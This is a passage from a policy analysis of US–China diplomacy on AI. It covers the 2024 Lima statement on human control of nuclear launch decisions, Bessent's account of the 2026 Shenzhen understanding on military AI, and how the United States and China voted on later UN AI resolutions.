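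These remarks are consistent with the nuclear policy, since a president can oppose limits on what companies build and still insist that a person decide whether to start a nuclear war. But the remarks make it less likely that he would accept human control as an international rule, which may be one reason his officials present it as a national commitment.

A diplomat's statement is evidence of a government's policy, but it doesn't show whether the military follows that policy. Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, keeps secret how its warning and launch systems work, so outsiders cannot check how much a human in the loop actually does.

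### What Xi means by human control

Chinese statements at the 2026 summits were more frequent but less specific. Stan quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the White House talks on 24 September, in which Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control". According to the same readout, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning. In Shenzhen, Xi again said that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

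This differs from the Lima principle, even though a rule for all AI would seem to include AI in nuclear forces, because people can keep control of a machine without making the decision to launch themselves. If the system described earlier, which a president authorises in advance to launch missiles automatically after a surprise attack, works as intended, its designers could say that it is under human control. Yet no person decides to launch at the moment of launch, and the most natural reading of the Lima statement is that a person should.

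Xi may well have meant both, but in a conversation about the safety of advanced AI, the more obvious meaning is that people must be able to stop or correct the systems they build. His remark is consistent with the Lima statement but does not repeat it.

The summits are also a limited guide to Chinese nuclear policy. China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, and governments discussed nuclear policy at length at the 2026 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). A sentence about launch decisions in a formal Chinese paper would be stronger evidence of China's position than any general remark by Xi about AI, so Chinese policy could be firmer than the summit accounts suggest.

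American and Chinese officials have had few chances to compare their nuclear policies in detail. They last held an arms-control meeting in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Beijing then declined another round, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 officials met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings, but to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. The last proper nuclear talks therefore came a year before the presidents' affirmation in Lima, and there has been no later round to build on it.

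### Proposals to build on Lima

Some Chinese scholars still treated the Lima statement as a live agreement in May 2026. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bringing it into the UN and other multilateral bodies, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun also proposed that China and the United States deepen the agreement by working out detailed, operational ways to assess and control the risks.

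Extending the Lima commitment to Britain and France would be easy, because they already have a commitment of their own that goes further. Russia would be harder to bring in, given Sullivan's account of its opposition to similar language. China was also a doubtful sponsor at the UN. Five months before Sun made his suggestion, his government had passed up a chance to support a version of it by abstaining on Mexico's resolution, which quoted the Lima statement.

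Sun's proposal for a deeper agreement addresses the weakness of the Lima text more directly. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, so the two countries would need red lines that both could accept. He might mean, for example, that AI may sort radar data but may not send a launch order. Such a rule would cover the steps before and after the leader's decision, which the Lima wording leaves out.

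Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed red lines in nuclear command among the subjects suitable for cooperation, but she attached conditions. She wrote that China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system defined by the United States alone, and that the two powers should not run AI governance as a closed club. Her first condition could seriously hinder efforts to deepen the Lima understanding, since the United States has the older and more detailed public policy and its officials would naturally start from that.

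Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, warned that one country could mistake an AI malfunction in the other for a deliberate attack. She proposed that the two sides run exercises on such scenarios, together or in parallel. An exercise might show officials whether they could recognise an accident in time, which a statement of principle would not.

According to the newsletter that collected these views, they are not official policy but help shape the debate in China. They show that specialists at leading Chinese universities still saw the statement as a foundation after Biden's presidency ended. A scholar at a state university would have been less likely to recommend building on it if Beijing had quietly decided to drop it.

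On the day Trump arrived in Beijing, Chatham House made the simpler suggestion that he and Xi could reaffirm the 2024 commitment and perhaps go beyond it. It said this could help the NPT review conference then meeting in New York, and cited reports of an emerging consensus at the conference. The presidents agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI, but if they discussed nuclear launch decisions, neither government emphasized it.

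### What Bessent reported after Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has the fullest account of his remarks. He called it "very important" that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

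The three versions differ in scope. The first would require a person to take part even when a program reroutes fuel trucks between two bases, since that is a military decision. The other two would not, because moving fuel is not a major action. The narrower reading is more plausible, as Bessent used "major" twice and neither army is likely to put a person behind every routine choice its software makes.

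As Treasury secretary, Bessent has no authority over the armed forces, but he leads the AI dialogue for the United States and had just returned from the summit, so he was well placed to know what the presidents had said. He also had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, since he was presenting it as one of the trip's main achievements. When the interviewer asked about competition, he said that rivalry over AI would not affect the agreement.

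Bessent also said that the leaders had held detailed discussions on preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026), an Azerbaijani account of the interview. Proliferation, the spread of these weapons to more countries, has little to do with who or what decides to use them. In the reported passages, Bessent did not connect it with AI.

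Trump gave a looser account at a White House press conference on the same day, describing something he and Xi were going to do rather than, as Bessent had, something they had already agreed. The technology "may be too super", he said, so he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found that no one had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

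The guardrails may have had nothing to do with weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) presents them as general safeguards for superintelligence and quotes Trump, via CBS News, as saying "Whoever wins SI wins". In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan suggested that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That aim would fit the incident channel or shared methods of testing models as well as a rule for the armed forces.

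The White House published a fact sheet on the trip that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

### The Chinese account

The official Chinese report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the agreement that Bessent described. It attributes remarks on AI only to Xi, and those cover only its safety risks and human control in general. The report does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons.

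Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed to map out an action plan" for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, but on AI it reported only Xi's view of what the two countries should do.

Bessent and Xinhua may have been describing the same exchange. Xi may have said that AI must stay under human control, and Trump may have agreed, perhaps with the armed forces in mind. Bessent may then have reported their agreement as a rule about military action. This is a guess, but it would explain both versions without assuming that anyone made something up.

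The presidents may also have made the agreement as Bessent described it, and Chinese officials may have left it out of their account. The two Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting showed that an omission from one text is weak evidence that Beijing rejected something. But the fuller Chinese account in 2024 appeared the same day, and no Chinese text confirming Bessent's wording was known by early December 2026.

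### The three-way declaration

On the afternoon of 19 November, after their own meeting, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin. It was the first three-way meeting between the leaders of the United States, China and Russia. This time the governments agreed on a text, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and the White House published as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

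Only the last of the declaration's four numbered points concerns nuclear weapons. In that point, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other points concern UN reform, supplies of refined fuel and the International Criminal Court.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, long before the Lima statement, and the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises repeated it in January 2022. Croucher points out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. He also notes that the new dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The Arms Control Association likewise found no steps in the text toward limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks.

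The declaration does not mention AI or human control. The leaders missed a good opportunity to add a clause on launch decisions, which would have fitted easily beside the one on nuclear war. Two of the three countries had already affirmed the principle of human control at presidential level.

The omission shows much less about what Trump and Xi thought of the Lima statement. Putin had to agree to every sentence in the declaration, and Russia had resisted such language before. The text was also very short, and the presidents had already discussed AI separately that day. The omission would be harder to explain if the same declaration had come from Trump and Xi alone.

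Disputes over warhead numbers may hold back the new dialogue. Trump told Fox News that China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy". He said that when he asked the Chinese to stop, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own, which he called hard for him to do. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February.

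Beijing's signals were mixed. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. But Global Times soon afterwards printed the familiar argument that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic because the arsenals are so unequal.

Affirming human control of launch decisions would avoid this dispute, because no country would have to give up warheads. Xi also asked the other two leaders for open lines of communication and ways of preventing and managing crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Human control would fit within that request, and a three-way statement on it would achieve part of what Sun had proposed. None of the leaders is known to have suggested one.

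### Shenzhen and Lima compared

| Point | Lima statement, November 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Major military actions", or in one version any military decision that AI makes |
| Human role | Humans "control" the decision | Humans are "involved" |
| Technology | Not specified in the nuclear clause | AI, which Bessent calls SI |
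| Source | Readouts from both governments | Bessent's interview; Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" |
| Chinese version | Almost the same words as the American one | Xi's general remark about human control of AI |
| Nuclear weapons | Named | Not named |

Using a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so Bessent's version covers it by implication. It also covers far more than nuclear war. If an AI program planned an attack on an enemy airfield and sent a thousand drones to carry it out without human approval, the Shenzhen understanding would forbid it, but the Lima statement would not apply.

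Missile defence is less clear. Suppose a warship has twenty seconds to stop a dozen incoming missiles, and its computer fires the interceptors without waiting for the crew. A navy would probably call this self-defence rather than a major action, particularly since a captain had switched the system on. But if the computer also fired at the launch sites on the enemy's coast, many people would call that a major action. The two governments have not published a definition that settles which actions count as major.

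The Lima statement is in some respects stronger than Bessent's formulations. On its better reading, the automatic launch system with simple sensors, a timer and no AI would breach it, because humans would have lost control of the decision. Bessent's first two formulations would not apply to the system because they concern only what AI does. His third would require a human to be "involved", but the government could argue that the president was involved when he authorised the system years earlier.

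A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. A technician who starts a program is involved in what follows, and so is an officer who watches a screen but has no power to stop anything. The American, British and French governments promise both "human control and involvement", which suggests that they see a difference between the two. The Lima understanding refers only to control, whereas Bessent described only involvement.

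Bessent was answering questions on television, so his exact wording should not be given too much weight. His remark that AI must not be "autonomous" comes closer to requiring human control. But there is no agreed text to check his words against, and their looseness differs from the Lima statement, a single sentence that officials worked on for about a year and both governments published.

### Reaffirmed, replaced or only similar

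The Shenzhen understanding does not reaffirm the Lima statement, because Bessent neither named nor clearly referred to that statement in the reported interview. He presented the agreement as an achievement of Trump's trip. This does not mean that Trump rejected what Biden had done, since Trump had little political reason to share the credit.

The case that it replaced the Lima statement is stronger. The same two governments, again at presidential level, have apparently accepted a broader rule that covers nuclear use along with other military action. If they had published Bessent's version together, the Lima statement would add little to it, except in cases such as the launch system without AI.

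But the two governments have not jointly published the Shenzhen understanding. For China, the only public evidence is a general remark that Xi had already made in September. It would be odd to say that a vaguer sentence, reported only by Bessent, has replaced the precise Lima sentence that both governments published. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore best described as similar to the Lima one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a joint text there could establish a firmer connection between the two.

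McGuire's prediction that nuclear use would remain "a class of one" has also held so far. He doubted that the two countries would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. There is no public evidence that either gave up anything in Shenzhen, because neither has said which of its weapons or programs the understanding would affect.

Neither government had renounced the Lima statement by early December 2026, but it was dormant, at least as a pledge between the two governments. The United States had restated the principle of human control as its own policy, in broader terms than the Lima statement. Xi's remarks were compatible with the statement, and Chinese scholars still wanted to build on it.

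The two governments could honour their pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use for years without discussing it, so the presidents' silence was weak evidence that it had lapsed. They had met several times since January 2025, and had even signed a declaration on nuclear war, without mentioning the pledge. A similar run of missed opportunities was better evidence that the Geneva channel had lapsed, because a dialogue exists only when people meet. Outsiders would learn that the pledge had failed only if one of the governments announced an automated launch system or somebody discovered one.

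## The UN resolutions both countries supported, and later US votes

Delegations at the United Nations vote in public and often explain their votes, so US policy there is easier to follow than the fate of the Geneva channel and the Lima statement, for which much of the evidence is a lack of public statements. In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on civilian AI. Under Trump, the United States has voted against several later UN texts on AI and rejected any UN authority over the technology. There are no reports that US delegates named either of the 2024 resolutions when explaining their positions.

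### What the Assembly asked for in 2024

American diplomats drafted resolution 78/265 and told the Assembly they had worked on it with more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), covers only civilian AI. Its stated purpose is to speed up progress on the 2030 Agenda, the development goals that UN members adopted in 2015.

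Most of the operative paragraphs encourage governments to take steps without specifying how. These steps include writing their own rules for AI, testing systems before release, letting users and outsiders report faults and incidents, supporting tools such as watermarks that identify machine-made content, and helping developing countries with infrastructure, skills and money. The strongest wording is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, though each government judges its own systems.

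China's text is shorter and mostly about capacity-building, meaning the equipment, training and institutions a country needs to develop and use AI. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, 2024) encourages richer countries to share knowledge, train staff and set up joint laboratories. It calls on UN agencies to provide "tailored assistance" within their existing budgets. It also asks the Secretary-General to report, during the session that opened in September 2025, on the particular difficulties developing countries face.

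| Point | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Formally submitted | 11 March 2024 | 25 June 2024 |
| Adopted without a vote | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| First sponsors | 55 | 28 |
| All sponsors | 123 | 143 |
| Main subject | Safe AI in the service of development | Helping developing countries build up AI |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
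| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The Chinese resolution reaffirms the American one, citing it by number, and in both the General Assembly resolves to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" means that no company or government has to hand over anything it wants to keep.

China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's draft resolution after it was submitted. The UN General Assembly's sponsor list for the American draft includes China among the countries that joined after submission. The General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the equivalent record for the Chinese draft, lists the United States the same way.

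The resolutions' first sponsors looked much like two camps. The American resolution's early sponsors included Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Western Europe, while the Chinese resolution's included Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both initial lists. By the time the General Assembly adopted the resolutions, the lists overlapped heavily, though Russia had sponsored only the Chinese resolution and India only the American one.

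### What each government wanted

In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that directed the United States to lead work on an international framework. The American resolution followed through on that order and took its key phrase from it, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* points out. The *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), described the aim as setting out "a shared approach to AI systems".

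The resolution won worldwide endorsement for American vocabulary without creating a rule or a new body. Its emphasis on development probably helped to bring in poorer countries, many of which had more reason to worry about being left without AI than about losing control of it.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said China proposed the resolution because the AI gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening, and because it wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, an Associated Press report. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) reports that he told the Assembly that most people, especially in developing countries, had yet to gain real access to the technology.

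Ten days before the vote, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Paragraph 6 of the Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". On the day the resolution passed, Fu told reporters that the American measures did nothing to foster such an environment and asked Washington to lift them.

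Neither government got quite what it wanted. Fu spoke of the UN's central role in AI governance, but paragraph 12 supports a central role for the UN only in "international development cooperation". Paragraph 6 applies to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, which is the American phrase. If Beijing cited paragraph 6 against the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, Washington could reply that the resolution excludes military AI and that military use is the reason for the ban. Beijing could answer that the ban also deprives hospitals and universities of chips. The paragraph allows both readings, which is probably why both governments could sponsor it.

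China made concessions too. Its text repeats most of the American definition of trustworthy AI, including "full respect" for human rights, but drops the words "privacy preserving". It also adds the principle of AI "for good for all", which Biden and Xi later repeated in Lima.

Neither side publicly described the two resolutions as a trade. Fu called them complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process, which suggests that American diplomats had worked on the Chinese text. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and the latest round in a tug of war over AI. These accounts are compatible, because sponsoring the other's text required very little of each government, and refusing would have made Washington look indifferent to poor countries or Beijing look indifferent to safety.

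### The first signs of change in 2025

The two resolutions mostly encouraged governments to do more of what they were already doing, so their effect on what governments did is hard to trace. It is unconfirmed whether the Secretary-General's report on developing countries was published. The institutional follow-up is clearer. In the Chinese resolution, the Assembly looked forward to a Global Digital Compact, which it adopted in September 2024. The plan for a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance came out of that compact.

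Before setting these up, the Assembly adopted a smaller resolution in July 2025, proposed by Tajikistan, on AI and development in Central Asia. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments* records no vote on it. The United States let it pass but put on record that it did not accept the paragraph reaffirming the 2030 Agenda. Its delegate called the agenda incompatible with American sovereignty. He also opposed a planned AI centre in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital, saying it would duplicate other work, and declined to support its costs.

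This objection also applies to the 2024 resolutions. Both reaffirm the 2030 Agenda near the beginning, and the American one, resolution 78/265, treats progress toward it as the purpose of safe AI. The Trump administration could hardly have sponsored that resolution again without rewriting it. But its delegate did not object to the parts of the Tajik text about cooperation or trustworthy AI, and he might well have treated the 2024 resolutions the same way if they had come up that day.

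In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, by consensus, a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American statement on the decision. The American delegation did object to another text at the same meeting. It demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

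Its silence on the panel therefore suggests that Washington found the idea acceptable, or at least not worth opposing. The administration may also not yet have settled its policy, which it did within a month. At a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance over AI.

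### Military AI: from yes to no

The United States changed its vote most clearly on military AI, which the two 2024 resolutions do not cover. In 2024 it voted for resolution 79/239, the General Assembly's first on AI in the military domain. In autumn 2025 it voted against the successor in the First Committee, where the text passed by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, as Klare reported. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. The other opponents were Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations.

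China must have voted for the text unless it missed the vote, since it neither voted against it nor abstained. Fu had told reporters in July 2024 that China was "in broad support" of a resolution on the subject.

The 2025 resolution urges states to work on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, and provides for a three-day meeting in Geneva to exchange views. The United States told the committee that the resolution risked leading to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" and over American "warfighters". It added that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

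This is an overblown description of a three-day informal meeting, but the delegation's objection to where the resolution might lead deserves more consideration. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, also began with informal meetings, in 2014. By 2025 an Assembly resolution was calling on governments to finish the elements of a possible international instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted against that resolution as well, while China abstained.

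The same history also weakens the argument. More than a decade of talks had not produced a treaty, and in November 2026 the Russian site 72news carried a report that the UN had put off discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028. A government that attends such meetings has many chances to prevent them from leading to controls.

The United States had voted for the 2024 text under Biden, so this vote shows a change, which the vote on Mexico's nuclear draft could not. The 2024 and 2025 texts were similar but not identical, and the meeting in Geneva may have reduced American support for the second, but the US delegation did not complain about any particular paragraph. It thanked the sponsors for their engagement and said it would welcome talks with other countries "outside the UN", so its main objection was to the venue.

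The explanation also mentions capacity-building, the subject of China's 2024 resolution, 78/311. The delegation said that the UN had no operational role in cyber security capacity-building "aside from facilitating voluntary mechanisms". Applied to AI, that view would conflict with the paragraph of the resolution that calls on UN agencies to provide assistance themselves. The delegation did not extend its view to AI, though it is hard to see why the administration would want UN agencies to do more on AI than on cyber security.

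### The vote on the scientific panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved Secretary-General António Guterres's 40 nominees for the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

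Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said the panel went well beyond the UN's "mandate and competence". She said that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed, and that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence. She also complained that the selection of the panel's members had not been transparent. Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese.

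The panel's job is to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and it has no power to regulate. Lovelace's point about authority is therefore weak if she meant the panel itself, but stronger if she meant that scientific assessments can shape later rules, as they have on climate change. But the United States could have foreseen that in August 2025, when it let the Assembly create the panel without asking for a vote.

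The change has at least two possible explanations. Washington may have objected mainly to the choice of members, which it could not have known about in August, or its position may have hardened after Kratsios spoke in September. The second is more likely, because Lovelace objected to both the selection and the UN's authority, but the reported passages of her statement are far more about the UN's authority.

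Paraguay's vote shows how little having co-sponsored a resolution commits a government to. Like the United States, Paraguay had co-sponsored resolution 78/265 in 2024, and nobody took its later vote against the panel as a rejection of that resolution.

### From Geneva to the votes of autumn 2026

The United States could take part in two meetings in mid-2026 without supporting the resolutions behind them. The exchange on military AI, the first of its kind under UN auspices, took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in July. The US role in either meeting is unconfirmed. If an American delegation spoke about testing and safety in July, it would have done some of what resolution 78/265 encourages, regardless of its government's view of the forum.

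In September the two countries argued openly at the Security Council. The Russian technology site CNews reported that the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, while China called for limits and close cooperation. Fu said the opposing position would help "some major powers" keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. Trump and Xi established their own AI dialogue in Washington that same month, so the United States was evidently willing to discuss AI risks with China, but not in a forum where 191 other countries had a say.

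On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Russia had written it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42 abstentions. China voted in favour. The American delegation criticised the draft and very probably voted against it, although EconoTimes does not state its vote outright.

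This time Japan, Switzerland and Norway joined the United States in voting against, and the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised objections. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed it properly. Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, a much narrower complaint than Lovelace's in February. Many of those objecting had supported the panel nine months earlier, so a vote against this text is poor evidence that a government opposes any UN role in AI.

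The Russian draft borrows from the American resolution, 78/265, which Russia did not co-sponsor in 2024. According to Kommersant, the draft calls for human rights to be protected at every stage of an AI system's life, in the same terms as paragraph 5 of that resolution. If the United States did vote no, it voted against a text that included a sentence from its own resolution, much as it had done with Mexico's draft and the Lima statement.

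Capacity-building, the subject of China's resolution, also came up again. Zambia, one of four countries on the first sponsor lists of both 2024 resolutions, abstained. It said that developing and least developed countries lacked secure funding to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. This is only one delegation's account, but if it is accurate, the encouragement given in 2024 had limited effect.

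The full Assembly was due to vote on the Russian draft in December. How the United States and China voted on any new text on military AI in autumn 2026 is unconfirmed.

| Date | Text | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI in Central Asia | No recorded vote | Dissociated from the paragraph on the 2030 Agenda | Raised no recorded objection |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Global Dialogue | Consensus | Did not ask for a vote | Joined the consensus |
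| 1 December 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Against | In favour, unless absent |
| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| 12 February 2026 | Members of the panel | 117–2–2 | Against | In favour |
| 24 November 2026 | Russian draft, in committee | 79–57–47 | Objected; very probably against | In favour |

### On the record, out of use or repudiated

Three claims about the 2024 resolutions are easy to confuse: that they remain on the record, that the United States no longer acts on them, and that it has repudiated them.

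It is not in dispute that the United States sponsored China's resolution and China sponsored the American one. Both will remain sponsors, whatever either government now thinks.

The second is mostly true, but only of the work the resolutions expected the UN to do. The United States opposed the panel's membership, declined to help pay for the centre in Dushanbe, and told the Security Council that it wanted no global governance of AI. It has also stopped working with China on these texts. The two countries are not known to have voted the same way in any recorded UN vote on AI from October 2025 to November 2026.

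However, the claim is harder to support for the many parts of resolution 78/265 that concern what governments do at home and with each other. The resolution lets each country regulate AI according to its own priorities, so a government that prefers light regulation can still honestly say it is following the text. Two items on the American agenda for the 2026 dialogue, warning of AI incidents and comparing ways of testing models before release, closely resemble what the resolution encourages. Bessent is not reported to have mentioned the resolution and would probably have proposed both items without it, but the United States has not abandoned everything in the text.

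The evidence does not support the third claim. The closest the United States came to repudiating the 2024 resolutions was its promise, when explaining its vote on military AI, to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". But neither resolution asserts such control, so a government could reject UN control without repudiating either. They create no rules and no body to enforce them, and in the American one the Assembly only recognises a need for "continued discussions on possible governance approaches".

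The explanation does not mention either resolution. Neither do Lovelace's statement on the panel, the American remarks on the Tajik text or the objection to the Russian draft, as the UN and the press reported them. These omissions are telling because the Trump administration has been willing to disown parts of an existing UN document. In the same explanation, it repeated its "strong disassociation" from five paragraphs of a UN report on cyber security, partly because the report mentioned gender and the development goals. Resolution 78/265 also refers to both subjects, but the administration is not known to have disassociated itself from any part of it.

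The Trump administration has rejected the 2030 Agenda, which is part of the basis for both resolutions. This breaks with the text Biden's diplomats wrote, and someone who regards the development goals as central to both resolutions could reasonably call it a repudiation in substance. But the administration has made the same objection to texts on peace education and landlocked countries. It objects to the agenda wherever it appears, so it would be a stretch to infer a decision about the two AI resolutions.

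China voted for the panel and for the Russian draft, and its officials still describe the UN as the main forum for governing AI. The resolutions have not lapsed, since China still acts on them. But the two countries no longer co-sponsor each other's resolutions, which was the practice that made these an understanding between them.

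## Why the three understandings fared differently

By December 2026 the 2026 dialogue had replaced the lapsed Geneva channel, and the Lima statement was dormant. The 2024 UN resolutions remained on the record, but the United States had turned against much of the UN's later work on AI. An explanation has to account for all three results, and for why the two governments resumed talks on AI in May 2026 rather than a year earlier. The table shows what we would expect under each of five common explanations.

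| Explanation | Geneva channel | Lima statement | 2024 UN resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump threw out Biden's work | Washington ends it in 2025 | Washington rejects it | Washington rejects them |
| Trump dislikes UN rules but not deals between leaders | Washington keeps it | Washington keeps it | Washington drops them |
| China wanted chips in return for talking about safety | It stalls under Biden and revives only if Washington eases its controls | China holds out for chips | No change in American votes |
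| The understandings asked for too little | It fades unless someone has a reason to meet | Both governments leave it alone | Both governments leave them alone |
| New dangers brought the governments together | It revives after a shock | The presidents return to it | American support for UN work grows |

### A new president and his predecessor's policies

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, along with other Biden orders, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy.

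In July 2025, the administration released an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. In it, the administration presents its revocation of Biden's order as a way of cutting red tape, because the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies).

Trump discarded Biden's AI policy within a week of taking office, but his January order does not mention China or any of the three understandings. Sandia National Laboratories traces Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, whose framework protected the human role in nuclear decisions, to the AI order that Trump revoked. Trump's reviewers therefore had a chance to drop that safeguard, but nine months later his diplomats were repeating the principle at the UN.

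The administration also kept research on AI safety. The Action Plan includes government research into how AI models work and how to control them, and tests of their reliability. Bessent later wanted to discuss some of the same subjects with China. In 2025, though, the plan treated China as a rival to study. It called for the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign AI projects.

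Sandia's researchers, who work at a US government laboratory, also note that the January order resembled two that Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020. He was returning to his own earlier policy as well as undoing Biden's, and someone who sees AI policy mainly as removing obstacles has little reason to call a meeting about risks. In April 2025 the researchers wrote that the administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue the talks with China, which suggests it was neglecting the talks more than deliberately ending them.

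Dislike of Biden probably affected how Trump's officials described their actions. They called the 2026 dialogue new and gave it a new name, and Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding without mentioning Lima. But that dislike can't explain why the silence began eight months before Trump took office, or why he later opened talks of his own. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese account, blames the standstill on the change of administration and refers to a "scheduled second round". Nobody had set a date for that round, so this account understates the responsibility of Biden's officials and Beijing.

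### UN rules and deals between leaders

A second argument is that Trump objects to rules written by international bodies, which could bind American companies and give other governments a say over them. A bargain with Xi carries less risk, because Trump can shape it himself and drop it when he likes.

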